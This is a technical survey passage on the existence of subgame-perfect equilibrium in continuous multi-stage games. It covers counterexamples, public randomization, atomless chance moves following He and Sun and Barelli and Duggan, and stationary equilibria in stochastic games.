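According to Harris, a counterexample needs at least two stages with at least two players in each. A single-stage game with compact action sets and continuous payoffs always has a Nash equilibrium. A two-stage game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium if only one player moves in the second stage, because the continuation payoffs then have no gaps. It also has one if only one player moves in the first stage, because upper hemicontinuity then guarantees that player a best choice.

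The greyhound game has one more stage than this minimum, and Harris wrote in 1990 that finding an example with only two would be of considerable interest. He found one with Robson and Reny, which appears in their 1995 paper. In Myerson and Reny's version, player 1 chooses a number x from −1 to 1 while player 2 chooses L or R. Players 3 and 4 see both choices, and then each chooses L or R. The payoffs are as follows.

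- Players 3 and 4 each get −x from choosing L and x from choosing R.
- Player 2 wants to match player 3. A player 2 who chose L gets 1 if player 3 also chooses L and −1 otherwise. A player 2 who chose R gets 2 if player 3 also chooses R and −2 otherwise.
- Player 1 loses 10 if players 3 and 4 choose differently. Player 1 also gains |x| if players 2 and 3 choose differently, loses |x| if they choose the same, and loses x² in any case.

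Players 3 and 4 both choose L if x is negative and R if x is positive, and are indifferent if x = 0. Let λ be the probability that player 2 chooses L. For any x other than 0, player 1 then expects

x(2λ − 1) − x².

If λ is above ½, player 1's best choice is x = λ − ½, which is positive and gives a positive payoff, while choosing 0 gives at most 0. Player 3 then chooses R, so player 2 should also choose R with probability 1, which contradicts λ being above ½. If λ is below ½, player 1 chooses a negative number and player 3 chooses L, so player 2 should choose L with probability 1, which contradicts λ being below ½.

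That leaves λ = ½. Player 1 now expects −x² from any x other than 0, so choices closer to 0 are better. Player 1 must therefore choose exactly 0 and get 0 from it, which is possible only if players 3 and 4 always make the same choice. Since they randomize independently, each must respond to each of player 2's choices with a pure action. Player 2 then gets 1 or −1 from L and 2 or −2 from R. These payoffs are never equal, so player 2 is unwilling to randomize.

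A fair coin restores the existence of an equilibrium here too. If players 3 and 4 both follow the coin when x = 0, they always match, and player 2's expected payoff is 0 from either action. Player 2 can then choose L with probability ½, and player 1 can do no better than choose 0.

### The existence theorem

Robson and colleagues prove that such signals are enough in a large class of games. They add public randomization, which means that at each stage all players see a random signal that does not affect payoffs, and they may condition their actions on it. Harris's 1990 version of the theorem covers any finite number of active players, a finite or infinite horizon, and chance moves. It makes these assumptions:

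- Action sets are compact and vary continuously with the history.
- Payoffs are bounded and vary continuously with the complete history.
- The probabilities of Nature's moves vary continuously with the history.
- At the start of each stage, all players see a number drawn uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1, independently of everything else.

Every game of this kind has an SPE in which strategies may depend on the signals. As with perfect information, the proof first finds the equilibrium paths by working backward, then builds strategies by working forward. Because players may randomize, a path is now a probability distribution over future moves.

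The backward part starts with the Nash equilibria of the last stage after each history. A public signal lets the players choose among these equilibria by lottery, for example by playing one if the signal is below 0.3 and another if it is higher. They can therefore achieve any weighted average of the equilibrium payoffs, so the set of continuation payoffs becomes convex. In Osborne's concert stage, where the equilibrium payoff pairs were (3, 1), (1, 3) and (¾, ¾), the players can achieve every pair in the triangle with these corners.

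At the next-to-last stage, each combination of actions leads to a set of possible continuations, and the players' incentives depend on which one would follow. Many ways of choosing a continuation for each combination leave this stage without an equilibrium. Simon and Zame (1990), in *Discontinuous Games and Endogenous Sharing Rules*, show that at least one way gives a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies if action sets are compact and the set of possible payoffs for each combination of actions is convex and varies upper hemicontinuously. They had in mind economic models where payoffs jump because the model leaves something undetermined, such as how two sellers with the same price divide the customers. They make this sharing rule part of the solution, whereas the usual approach fixes it before looking for an equilibrium.

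Their proof, as Harris explains it, replaces the action sets with finite grids. Each grid game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, whatever continuations we choose, and as the grids get finer, some subsequence of these equilibria converges. The proof then needs convexity, because two nearby outcomes may have different continuations in every grid game but merge into one outcome in the limit. After the merged outcome, the players must follow each continuation with some probability. Without a signal, that lottery may not be an equilibrium continuation, but it is an average of equilibrium continuations, so any convex set that contains them also contains the lottery. In the greyhound game, "C wins by a nose" and "D wins by a nose" merge into a tie, and the average of their continuations is the coin toss.

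In the limit, a player may still have actions that give a higher payoff than the equilibrium does. In Harris's version of the argument, the player's mixed action assigns probability zero to the set of these actions. We can therefore change what follows them without affecting the equilibrium payoffs, and we choose the continuation that is worst for that player. Deviating to one of these actions then no longer raises the player's payoff, because the player's equilibrium payoff in every grid game was at least as high as this worst case, and this inequality still holds in the limit.

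We then collect all the equilibrium paths that arise in this way, across all the continuations that work. Harris shows that the resulting set is again compact, nonempty and upper hemicontinuous, so with a new signal the argument applies one stage earlier. Without signals, the argument can fail. In the greyhound game, the bettors' payoffs converge to (0, 0) as their contributions shrink. But when they contribute nothing, the referees can produce only the pairs (2pq − 1, 2(1 − p)(1 − q) − 1), which do not include (0, 0). Gaps in the payoffs at the referees' stage thus cause upper hemicontinuity to fail two stages earlier. With a coin, the bettors' possible payoffs fill the triangle with corners (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which contains (0, 0).

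The forward part starts with any path that the backward part found for the whole game. This path is a mixture of paths, and the opening signal determines which of them the players follow. That path specifies the players' mixed actions in the opening stage and, for each outcome of that stage, a lottery over continuations. The next signal determines the result of the lottery. As in the proof for perfect information, if one player deviates, the others respond with the continuation that is worst for that player, so the strategies form an SPE. If two or more players deviate at once, the players can follow any continuation, because an SPE only rules out gains from deviating alone.

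Harris kept track of paths because a path already contains the continuations that support it. Keeping track of payoffs alone would be simpler, but in the forward part we would then have to find, after every combination of actions, continuation payoffs that make a given payoff an equilibrium payoff. We would also have to coordinate these choices across uncountably many histories so that the strategies are measurable, and in 1990 Harris did not know how to do this. Two later papers prove existence differently, though both still rely on public signals. Robson and Reny (2002), in *Existence of subgame perfect equilibrium with public randomization*, gave a short proof that uses payoffs instead of paths. Mariotti (2000), in *Subgame-perfect equilibrium outcomes in continuous games of almost perfect information*, based the proof on the theory of weak integration.

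### Can we assume that players share a signal?

Harris describes a dilemma. If public signals violate the spirit of noncooperative game theory, in which players choose independently, then the greyhound game suggests that games with continuous choices are somehow pathological. But if we need continuous choices, we must accept the signals.

One argument for signals is that a solution concept should be robust, meaning that it should not exclude outcomes that are limits of equilibria in nearly identical games or of near-equilibria in the same game. For every ε > 0, the greyhound game has a near-equilibrium in which bettor A contributes ε, bettor B contributes nothing, and both referees would name D after a tie. Bettor A gets −ε and could never get more than 0, so A can gain at most ε by deviating, and everyone else's choice is optimal. As ε shrinks to zero, the outcome converges to a tie decided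 by a shared coin toss. Anyone who accepts limits of near-equilibria must therefore accept an outcome that the referees can produce only with a common signal.

Harris showed in 1990 that SPE with public signals include all such limits. He thought it plausible that no smaller extension of the concept would be enough, but had not proved it. By 1995, Robson and colleagues were arguing that public randomization is the minimal robust extension of SPE in this class of games. The case for a signal at every stage of every game depends on wanting a robust concept, meaning one that survives small changes to the game. A single coin toss after a tie would be enough just to give the greyhound game an equilibrium.

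A drawback of public signals is that they also add equilibria to games that already had some. Osborne doubted the equilibrium of the concert example in which player 1 stays at home, because player 2 would take a trip to the concert as a sign that player 1 intends to play B. This reasoning is called forward induction. But suppose that a fair coin decides between the two pure equilibria of the concert stage. Going to the concert is then worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 to player 1, the same as staying at home. Since player 1 is indifferent and might go anyway, player 2 can infer nothing from the trip, and the equilibrium in which player 1 stays at home survives. Gul and Pearce (1992), in *Forward Induction and Public Randomization*, prove that this happens generally in finite games with stages. With public signals, any probability distribution over outcomes that an SPE can produce also comes from an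 SPE that forward induction cannot rule out.

A more basic objection is that real players may have no such signal. Gul and Pearce reply that publicly observed random events are everywhere. Modelers leave them out for the same reason they leave out the private randomizing devices players use to carry out mixed strategies. Harris adds that players must somehow coordinate on one equilibrium in any case, and that a signal only lets them coordinate on a randomly chosen one.

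These replies are convincing for two firms that read the same news every morning, but less so for two referees in separate rooms. Both referees must see the signal after the bettors have moved and before making their own decisions, and both must know which result stands for which greyhound. Gul and Pearce say that the chance to observe a public random variable at the right time is crucial to their results. If the players lack such a signal, the theorem applies to a different game from the one they are playing. In the greyhound game, the lack of a signal would hardly change the prediction, because a bettor can create one with almost no loss of payoff, and the near-equilibria have almost the same outcome as the equilibrium with a coin.

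In long repeated games, players can sometimes take turns instead of tossing a coin. Two players who want to average the payoffs (3, 1) and (1, 3) can alternate between them. *The Dispensability of Public Randomization* (1991) shows that if players discount the future little enough, they can achieve every payoff in the folk theorem with signals exactly, without using signals. But signals can still matter at any given discount factor. In an example from *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games* (2010), the set of SPE payoffs without signals is not convex, however large the discount factor. The referees cannot take turns because they decide only once.

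Some games don't need public signals because Nature's moves already provide enough randomness. Barelli and Duggan (2021), in *Subgame-perfect equilibrium in games with almost perfect information*, show that public signals add no new SPE payoffs if Nature's moves are atomless, meaning that each outcome of a chance move has probability zero.

Myerson and Reny (2020), in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games*, keep the original game and change what counts as a solution. They take limits of the outcome distributions that near-equilibria produce, without requiring any strategies to generate the limit. This adds no coin to the rules, but it may predict that players 3 and 4 act in perfect agreement while leaving their means of coordination unspecified. They also note that it is unknown whether correlated strategies can always produce such a limit when uncorrelated ones cannot. Greinecker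 and colleagues instead restrict the class of games by assuming that players observe earlier actions through noisy signals whose probabilities vary continuously with those actions. They obtain equilibria in ordinary strategies, but their assumption excludes games in which players see continuous choices exactly, such as the greyhound game.

### Games that need no signal

Harris identifies three classes of games in which an SPE exists without public signals.

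If there are finitely many actions at every history, there are only finitely many histories of each length. A sequence of different histories of the same length therefore cannot converge, so the players cannot lose a shared signal because two outcomes become the same in the limit. As a result, gaps in the set of continuation payoffs, like those in the concert example, do not prevent an equilibrium from existing. Existence can fail even when only one player has a continuous choice, as player 1 does in the two-stage counterexample.

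Two-player zero-sum games need no public signal even with continuous choices, because all equilibria of a subgame have the same payoffs. If player 1 can guarantee v and player 2 can hold player 1 to v, every equilibrium gives (v, −v). A signal may therefore change the players' moves but not their expected payoffs. Harris uses this to remove the signals one stage at a time. Wherever the players would have used a signal to choose among continuations, they can follow any one of them without changing the incentives at earlier stages.

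The remaining class is games with perfect information and no chance moves. Only one player moves at a time, so players have nothing to coordinate within a stage and need no signal. Harris's 1985 theorem guarantees an SPE in pure strategies for these games. Perfect-information games with chance moves can need a signal, even when the probabilities vary continuously with the history. Harris stated the opposite in 1990, but Luttmer and Mariotti disproved it in 2003 with a five-stage game in which players take turns.

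## How chance moves destroy or restore existence

By Harris's 1985 theorem, a continuous game always has a subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE) if players move one at a time and nothing is left to chance. An SPE may not exist if the game has a chance move whose range of outcomes can shrink to a single one. But a chance move that always has a continuous range of outcomes can restore existence by taking the place of a public signal.

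### A game with one chance move

Luttmer and Mariotti's 2003 comment on the paper by Robson and colleagues contains a game with perfect information that has no SPE, even in mixed strategies. It has four active players and five stages:

1. Player 1 chooses a number a₁ from 0 to 1.
2. Player 2 chooses a number a₂ from 0 to 1.
3. Nature draws x uniformly from the interval from −r to r, where r = 2 − a₁ − a₂.
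4. Player 3 either stops the game or passes the move to player 4.
5. If player 3 passes, player 4 picks L or R.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 3 stops | a₁ | 2a₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Player 3 passes, player 4 picks L | 2a₁ | a₂ | 2 | −x |
| Player 3 passes, player 4 picks R | 0 | 0 | 0 | x |

(The numbers for players 3 and 4 are one choice that leads to the equilibria Luttmer and Mariotti describe. Others would do as well.)

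If x is negative, player 4 would pick L, so player 3 passes, and players 1 and 2 get (2a₁, a₂). If x is positive, player 4 would pick R, so player 3 stops, and players 1 and 2 get (a₁, 2a₂). When a₁ + a₂ is below 2, these two cases are equally likely and x = 0 has probability zero. Player 1 expects 3a₁/2 and player 2 expects 3a₂/2, so each wants to make their own number as high as possible.

But if both choose 1, the interval shrinks to a point and Nature can only draw x = 0. Player 4 is then indifferent. If player 4 picks L with probability q, player 3 expects 2q from passing and 1 from stopping, so player 3's best choice depends on whether q is less than, equal to, or greater than 1/2.

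| Chance q that player 4 picks L | Player 3's choice | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | Stops | 1 | 2 |
| Exactly ½ | Passes with any probability p | 1 | 2 − 3p/2 |
| Above ½ | Passes | 2q | q |

These payoff pairs form a bent line that runs from (1, 2) down to (1, ½) and then up to (2, 1). The set is not convex, because the point halfway between its two ends, (3/2, 3/2), is not in it.

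The argument that no SPE exists starts with player 2's decision after player 1 has chosen 1. Any a₂ below 1 gives player 2 a payoff of 3a₂/2, which can get arbitrarily close to 3/2 but never reach it. Player 2 therefore has a best choice only if a₂ = 1 gives at least 3/2. According to the table, this requires player 3 to stop with probability at least two thirds, and player 1 then gets exactly 1.

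Player 1 can do better by choosing a number a₁ below 1. Player 2 then chooses 1, and player 1 gets 3a₁/2, which is 1.35 for a choice of 0.9 and 1.485 for 0.99. This payoff keeps rising as a₁ approaches 1, but choosing 1 itself gives only 1. Player 1 therefore has no best choice, and a lottery does not help.

A fair public coin toss after Nature's move would solve the problem. If both numbers are 1, player 4 plans to pick L after heads and R after tails, so player 3 passes after heads and stops after tails. Players 1 and 2 then get (2, 1) or (1, 2) with equal probability. Each has an expected payoff of 3/2, and neither gains by choosing a lower number.

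Player 3 cannot achieve this by tossing a private coin. If player 4 always picked L, player 3 would pass every time. Player 3 is willing to randomize only if player 4 picks L exactly half the time, but then half of all passes end in R, which gives players 1 and 2 nothing. With a public coin, player 3 knows which pick to expect and passes only when it is L.

### The claim that the example corrected

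Robson and colleagues argued in their Proposition 36 that games with perfect information do not need public signals. According to Barelli and Duggan, they wrongly assumed that the sets of continuation payoffs in such games are always convex. The sets are convex when only one move remains. At x = 0, for example, player 4's possible lotteries give players 1 and 2 the payoffs on a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). But player 3's choice depends on which lottery player 4 would use, and one stage earlier the line has a bend. Barelli and Duggan note that the error does not affect the 1995 result for two-player zero-sum games, whose proof uses only the forward part of the argument.

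Harris's proof for games without chance does not need convexity, because a player who moves alone chooses one action and one continuation after it, and a limit of equilibrium continuations is again an equilibrium continuation. But Nature averages over many continuations. As a₁ and a₂ approach 1, the payoffs of players 1 and 2 approach the average of (2, 1) and (1, 2). When all the draws merge into x = 0, this average would have to be an equilibrium payoff pair of a single subgame. It is not, so upper hemicontinuity fails, as it did when the greyhounds' close finishes merged into a tie.

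Games of perfect information with chance moves are common in applied work. Luttmer and Mariotti mention, for example, models of consumers whose preferences change over time. Economists treat each later self of the consumer as a separate player, so the players move one at a time, and Nature also moves if the future is uncertain.

Suppose we remove player 4 and let player 3 decide alone between (2a₁, a₂) and (a₁, 2a₂). Player 3 prefers the first pair if x is negative and the second if x is positive, and is indifferent if x = 0. If player 3 picks the first pair with probability p when both numbers are 1, player 1 gets 1 + p and player 2 gets 2 − p. Both need at least 3/2, so p must be exactly ½. This four-stage game therefore has an SPE, but not one in pure strategies. Robson and colleagues had a four-stage game with the same property in their 1995 paper, as Chen, He and colleagues (2019) note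 in *Does randomization matter in dynamic games?*

### A small amount of noise

He and Sun place Luttmer and Mariotti's game in a family of games with a parameter ε between 0 and 1. Nature draws x from the wider interval from −(r + ε) to r + ε, and player 4 is indifferent whenever x lies between −ε and ε. Setting ε = 0 gives the original game. For any positive ε, the interval Nature draws from has positive length even if players 1 and 2 both choose 1.

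Every game in the family with a positive ε has an SPE in pure strategies in which players 1 and 2 both choose 1. If x is negative, player 3 passes and player 4 would pick L. Otherwise, player 3 stops and player 4 would pick R. These two cases are equally likely whatever players 1 and 2 choose, so their expected payoffs are 3a₁/2 and 3a₂/2. Choosing 1 is therefore optimal for both, and each gets 3/2.

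When both have chosen 1, player 4 is indifferent after every draw, and the sign of x serves only as a coin toss. With ε = 0.001, x is always within a thousandth of zero, but the players can still see whether it is negative. At ε = 0, x is always zero, so it can't serve as a coin toss. The payoffs (3/2, 3/2) are available at every positive ε, but the game has no equilibrium at ε = 0. A modeler who left out a tiny shock for simplicity could turn a game with a pure equilibrium into one without any equilibrium.

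He and Sun also calculate all the payoffs that players 1 and 2 can expect before Nature moves. Nature's draw falls in the range where player 4 is indifferent with probability ε/(r + ε). After any one draw in this range, the possible payoff pairs form the bent line, stretched in proportion to a₁ and a₂. Their averages over the whole range fill the triangle with corners (a₁, 2a₂), (a₁, a₂/2) and (2a₁, a₂). The averaging makes the set convex even though no player sees a public signal.

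### Why averaging fills the gaps

A simpler case shows how this works. Nature draws x uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1, and after every draw the remaining game has exactly two equilibrium payoff pairs, (2, 1) and (1, 2). Which pair the players get may depend on x. Suppose they play the first equilibrium if x is below some number λ and the second otherwise. Their expected payoffs are then

λ(2, 1) + (1 − λ)(1, 2) = (1 + λ, 2 − λ).

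Varying λ from 0 to 1 gives every point on the line segment between the two pairs, which is their convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains them). The set of averages is therefore the same as if the players could reach any point on the segment after each draw.

This does not work if Nature has only a few possible outcomes. If Nature tosses a fair coin, the players can assign an equilibrium to each side, but the only possible average payoffs are (2, 1), (3/2, 3/2) and (1, 2). A die gives seven points on the line. More outcomes make the gaps between points smaller, but the gaps disappear only if the chance move is atomless, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability.

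The general result is a form of Lyapunov's theorem. Let F(s) be a closed set of payoff vectors for each outcome s of an atomless chance move, with all the sets inside some common bound and varying measurably with s. Then

∫ F(s) = ∫ co F(s),

where co F(s) is the convex hull of F(s), and the integral of a set is the collection of all averages we can get by picking one point from F(s) for each s. The right-hand side is convex, so the left-hand side is too.

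The chance move may also affect payoffs. Suppose it determines tomorrow's temperature and everyone sees the exact figure. The first few digits matter for the harvest, but whether the tenth decimal is odd or even has almost no effect on anyone's payoff and works almost as well as a fair coin. Lyapunov's theorem turns this approximation into an exact result.

The example also shows that the atomless condition assumes all players see the random outcome in enough detail to use it as a signal and agree on what it stands for. If they see only a temperature rounded to the nearest degree, their signal is not atomless, and gaps can remain. The objections to public signals therefore apply here in part, although the modeler does not have to add a random event because the model already contains one.

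### He and Sun's theorems

He and Sun use this property to prove existence without public signals. Their Theorem 1 keeps the compactness and continuity assumptions of the theorem with public randomization, and also assumes that Nature moves in every stage and that its move is atomless after every history.

Any such game with almost perfect information has an SPE, possibly in mixed strategies, and its equilibrium payoff correspondence is upper hemicontinuous with compact values. The theorem with public randomization is a special case, because a public signal is an atomless chance move that does not affect payoffs.

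In He and Sun's model, Nature moves at the same time as the players in each stage, and everyone sees the result before the next stage. They point out that the chance move in the last stage of a finite game does not have to be atomless, since no later player can respond to it. Atomlessness is also unnecessary in stages with only one active player and no chance move, and that player can use a pure action.

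Theorem 2 is about games with perfect information, where Nature also moves alone. The chance moves must be atomless, but Nature need not move in every stage. The conclusion is stronger, because the game always has an SPE in pure strategies. In the four-stage game above, player 3 had to randomize because all the draws had merged into x = 0. If the draws had stayed spread out, player 3 could have used the sign of x instead.

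#### How the proof works

As in the earlier proofs, the argument first works backward to find the possible equilibrium payoffs and then forward to build strategies. Let Q(h, a, s) be the set of equilibrium payoffs in the next stage, after the history h, the actions a and Nature's move s. Before they know s, the players can expect any payoff vector in

P(h, a) = ∫ Q(h, a, s) = ∫ co Q(h, a, s),

where the integral is taken over the distribution of s after h. The second expression shows that P(h, a) is convex, which is what Simon and Zame's theorem needs to provide an equilibrium of the current stage. It also shows that P is upper hemicontinuous. An average of convex sets that vary upper hemicontinuously has this property if the probabilities vary continuously, but an average of sets with gaps may not. The same argument then works one stage earlier.

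With perfect information, the players do not need convexity, so the atomless condition serves only to preserve upper hemicontinuity when Nature moves.

In the forward part, the players must turn an expected payoff vector back into a plan for every outcome s. Lyapunov's theorem guarantees that a suitable plan exists after each history and each combination of actions, but the plans must also fit together into measurable strategies. With a public signal, Robson and colleagues could ensure this with a standard method for representing random variables. He and Sun instead use Jean-François Mertens's 2003 "measurable 'measurable choice' theorem", which they call "deep".

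With only two payoff pairs, we can write down the choice that Mertens's theorem provides. To give the players an average of (1 + λ, 2 − λ), the rule selects (2, 1) if x is below λ and (1, 2) otherwise. This single rule covers every average and every draw, and it varies with both in a regular way. Mertens proved that such a rule exists much more generally, even if the available payoffs and Nature's probabilities change with the history. The players then respond to deviations as in the earlier proofs.

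#### In what sense the condition is minimal

He and Sun call the atomless condition minimal in a particular sense, and two counterexamples support this. The first is the two-stage game of Robson and colleagues, which has no moves by Nature and no SPE. The second comes from He and Sun's family of games, in which Nature does move. If we treat ε as part of the history, the chance move is atomless everywhere except at ε = 0 and a₁ = a₂ = 1, and this single exception rules out an SPE.

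Some games have an SPE without satisfying the condition. Dice rolls, for example, are not atomless, but they do not prevent existence when players move one at a time. He and Sun show that Theorem 2 still holds if, at some stages, Nature chooses from a fixed finite set of outcomes that does not depend on the history. Earlier choices may change the probabilities of these outcomes but cannot make two of them merge, so the players never lose a distinction they were using. With simultaneous moves, a fixed finite set is not enough, because the sets of continuation payoffs must also be convex. The counterexample without Nature shows this, since it is the case where the set has only one outcome.

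Two-player zero-sum games with perfect information do not need the atomless condition either. In a preliminary draft, Chen and colleagues prove that such games have a pure-strategy SPE if payoffs, action sets and Nature's probabilities are continuous and the game is continuous at infinity. They start from a mixed-strategy SPE and replace each lottery with any one of the actions it might select. The player who moves is indifferent between these actions, and because the game is zero-sum, so is the opponent. The replacement therefore changes nobody's payoff or incentives.

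The draft also shows that this argument depends on the game being zero-sum. In a small three-player example, player 1 gets at most 1 in any pure-strategy SPE but gets 1.5 in an SPE where all players randomize. In the four-stage game above, player 3 is indifferent at x = 0, but player 3's choice there matters a great deal to players 1 and 2.

### Payoffs that jump with the state

Theorems 1 and 2 require payoffs to vary continuously with Nature's moves, which economists often call the state. This excludes some ordinary situations, such as a tariff that applies only when the exchange rate falls below a certain level, so that an importer's costs jump at that level. Players choose their actions but not the state, so He and Sun argue that there is little reason to require continuity in the state.

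He and Sun's Theorems 3 and 4 extend the results for almost perfect and perfect information to games in which payoffs, action sets and Nature's probabilities are continuous in the players' actions but only measurable in the state. They can therefore jump as the state changes, and need only be regular enough for expected payoffs to exist. To allow this, He and Sun assume that the game is continuous at infinity and strengthen the condition on chance moves. Each stage must have a fixed atomless reference distribution, such as the uniform distribution on an interval. After every history, Nature's distribution must have a density relative to this reference. The density must vary continuously with the players' earlier actions and stay within an integrable bound.

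Without the stronger condition, payoffs that jump as the state varies could also jump as a player's action varies. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, one equal to a player's earlier action and the other drawn uniformly from an interval. The second number makes the state atomless. But if payoffs jump when the first number reaches ½, they also jump when the player's action reaches ½, and the player may have no best choice. With a continuous density, a small change in the action only slightly changes the probability that the state crosses the threshold, so expected payoffs do not jump.

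No atomless reference distribution works for Luttmer and Mariotti's game, because Nature draws x = 0 for certain when both numbers are 1, and a distribution concentrated at a single point has no density relative to an atomless one.

These theorems also weaken the definition of an SPE slightly. A strategy profile must be optimal after almost all histories, so players may have profitable deviations after some outcomes of Nature's moves, as long as these outcomes have probability zero under the reference distributions. But the strategies must be optimal after every sequence of actions by the players, including actions the strategies don't prescribe, so the definition still rules out empty threats.

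The 2015 version of He and Sun's paper applies the result to a market in which several firms sell the same good. In each period, all firms observe a demand shock and then choose their outputs simultaneously. The price depends on the current shock and on current and past outputs, because consumers' earlier purchases can affect how much they want now. Prices and costs may jump with the shock but must be continuous in outputs. If the shock has a suitable density and firms discount the future, the market has an SPE.

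The proof is much harder than in the continuous case because He and Sun cannot approximate the game by finite games in the usual way. They use Lusin's theorem, which lets them treat a measurable function as continuous after removing a set of states with arbitrarily small probability. With it, they extend Simon and Zame's theorem to payoffs that are only measurable in the state. They then divide the histories into countably many well-behaved pieces, construct strategies on each piece and put the pieces together.

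He and Sun combine the two approaches in their *Supplement to "Dynamic games with (almost) perfect information"* (2020) by splitting the state into two parts. One part must have a density, and payoffs may jump with it. The other part needs no density and can even be a fixed function of the players' actions, but everything must vary continuously with it. In the example of the state with two numbers, payoffs could jump with the number that Nature draws, but not with the number that copies the player's action.

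### Removing the signals from an equilibrium

Barelli and Duggan instead start from an SPE with public signals, which Robson and colleagues proved exists. Their main theorem is that if Nature's moves are atomless, any such equilibrium can be replaced by one without signals that gives every player the same expected payoff at the start. An SPE without signals therefore exists in these games too.

A variation on Osborne's concert example illustrates the replacement. Nature first draws the quality of the concert, x, uniformly from 0 to 1, and both players see it. If they then coordinate on B, they get (3x, x), and if they coordinate on S, they get (x, 3x). If a fair public coin decides between these two equilibria, each player expects 2x after seeing the quality and 1 before seeing it.

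To remove the coin, the players can choose B if x is below some number c and S otherwise. Averaging over all qualities gives

- player 1: ½ + c²,
- player 2: 3/2 − c².

Both players get 1 if c² = ½, so c is about 0.707. If the range of qualities were divided at ½, as if x were a simple coin toss, player 1 would get only 0.75 and player 2 would get 1.25, because the good concerts would all go to player 2. The replacement has to account for the direct effect of Nature's move on payoffs.

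It also changes the players' expected payoffs after Nature's move, though not before it. Once they have seen a quality of 0.9, both players expect 1.8 with the coin, whereas without it they get 0.9 and 2.7.

In a game with several stages, the new plan must preserve the expected payoffs of every combination of first-stage actions, even those the players do not intend to choose. Otherwise, removing a signal could make an earlier deviation profitable. Let E(y, z) be the set of equilibrium payoffs after the first-stage actions y and Nature's first move z. After each z, an equilibrium that uses the first signal gives the players an average of payoffs in E(y, z). Its expected payoffs therefore belong to ∫ co E(y, z), which equals ∫ E(y, z) because Nature's move is atomless. Mertens's theorem then provides a measurable way to select one payoff vector from E(y, z) for each y and z without changing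 the expected payoffs of any y.

The players keep their first-stage strategies, which are still optimal because every combination of actions is worth as much as before. From the second stage on, they follow new equilibrium strategies that produce the selected payoffs. These strategies do not depend on the first signal but may depend on later ones, so the same procedure is used to remove the second signal, then the third, and so on. Each round leaves all earlier moves unchanged. The moves in stages 1 and 2 are final after the first round, and those in stage 3 are final after the second. The final moves of all stages together form a strategy profile without any signals. Since payoffs are continuous, this profile is an SPE with the original expected payoffs.

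Barelli and Duggan slightly weaken the condition that chance moves be atomless in every stage. They allow a chance move with atoms if the players have no real choice in the following stage and Nature's next move is atomless. The players can then use that next move in place of both signals before they make another decision.

Both proofs use averaging over atomless moves and Mertens's theorem. He and Sun need the theorem to build strategies from a set of possible payoffs, while Barelli and Duggan need it to replace a signal in strategies that already exist. He and Sun's proof is longer but does not depend on the 1995 theorem. It also gives pure strategies when players move one at a time and extends to payoffs that are discontinuous in the state. Barelli and Duggan require continuity in the state, and their condition does not allow an arbitrary series of stages in which players take turns without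 a chance move.

For games with atomless chance moves, He and Sun show that an SPE exists without public signals, but this leaves open whether signals make further equilibrium payoffs possible. Barelli and Duggan show that signals do not change the set of payoffs that an SPE can give at the start of the game. An economist who studies such a game can therefore assume a public signal for convenience.

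## Stochastic games, in which a state evolves with play

In many models, the past matters only through a few current quantities, such as the number of fish in a lake or each firm's capital. A stochastic game collects these quantities in a state. In each period, the players all see the current state z and simultaneously choose actions, which we write together as y. Player i receives a payoff uᵢ(y, z), and Nature then draws the next state from a known distribution μ(· | y, z). A stochastic game is therefore a game of almost perfect information in which the players and Nature take turns.

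Players in an SPE may respond to the whole history, whereas a stationary strategy depends only on the current state. A stationary equilibrium is a profile of stationary strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone, whatever the initial state. It is always an SPE, because the game remaining after any history is the same as a new game starting in the current state.

In *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, Levy (2013) gives two reasons to look for a stationary equilibrium. Two histories that lead to the same state leave the players with the same options and preferences, so we might expect the same behavior after both. Stationary strategies are also simple and easy to carry out.

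### Finitely many states

Suppose two boats share a lake and have a discount factor of 0.9. While the lake is healthy, a boat earns 2 per period by fishing lightly and 3 by fishing heavily. If either boat fishes heavily, the lake is empty from the next period on and both earn 0. If both fish lightly forever, each gets a discounted total of 20, while a boat that switches to heavy fishing gets only 3, so light fishing is a stationary equilibrium. Unlike trigger strategies, it requires no memory of past play, because the empty lake is the punishment. Heavy fishing by both boats is also a stationary equilibrium, because a boat that expects the other to empty the lake anyway is better off earning 3 than 2.

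*Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) dates the theory to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on two-player zero-sum games. We can solve such a game by guessing what each state is worth to player 1. At each state, we solve the one-stage game in which player 1 receives the current payoff plus the discounted guess for the next state. The values of these games become the next guess. If two guesses differ by at most d, the next ones differ by at most δd, where δ < 1 is the discount factor, so the guesses converge to the same values wherever we start. Optimal mixed actions in the one-stage games built from these values form a stationary equilibrium.

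Without the zero-sum assumption, a one-stage game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so solving it may not give a unique next guess. Fink and Takahashi still proved that every discounted game with finitely many states and actions has a stationary equilibrium, and *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) states the theorem for any discount factor below 1.

The proof looks for a fixed point among strategies instead of values. Take a stationary profile x, and let vᵢ(z) be the most that player i can get from state z if the others follow x. Player i's best responses are the stationary strategies that use only actions maximizing

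uᵢ(y, z) + δᵢ E[vᵢ(next state)]

at each state, given the others' mixed actions. Any lottery over best actions is also a best response, so the set of best responses is convex. Since vᵢ varies continuously with x, limits of best responses are best responses too. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others, and it is an SPE by the one-shot deviation principle.

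With a continuum of states, this argument can fail. In a sequence of stationary strategy profiles, two players might switch between L and R in step as the state varies, with the switches becoming more frequent along the sequence. In the limit, each player tosses a separate coin at every state, so they lose their coordination, as the referees did in the greyhound game.

### How smoothly must the state respond to actions?

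The first question is whether an SPE exists at all, stationary or not. Suppose an agent has 12 units of output, consumes some and keeps the rest as capital. Consuming 2 units leaves 10, and consuming 2.001 leaves 9.999. A continuous payoff that depends on tomorrow's capital therefore hardly changes, as weak continuity of the transition requires. But the probability that tomorrow's capital is at least 10 falls from 1 to 0. Norm continuity rules out this jump, because it requires a small change in actions to change the probability of every event only slightly, with the same bound for all events.

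Mertens and Parthasarathy proved that an SPE exists if transitions are norm-continuous in actions. Their theorem does not require atomless transitions, and it allows payoffs and transitions to jump as the state varies. Norm continuity holds automatically if there are finitely many actions. With continuous actions, norm continuity excludes models like the one above, in which part of the state depends deterministically on an action.

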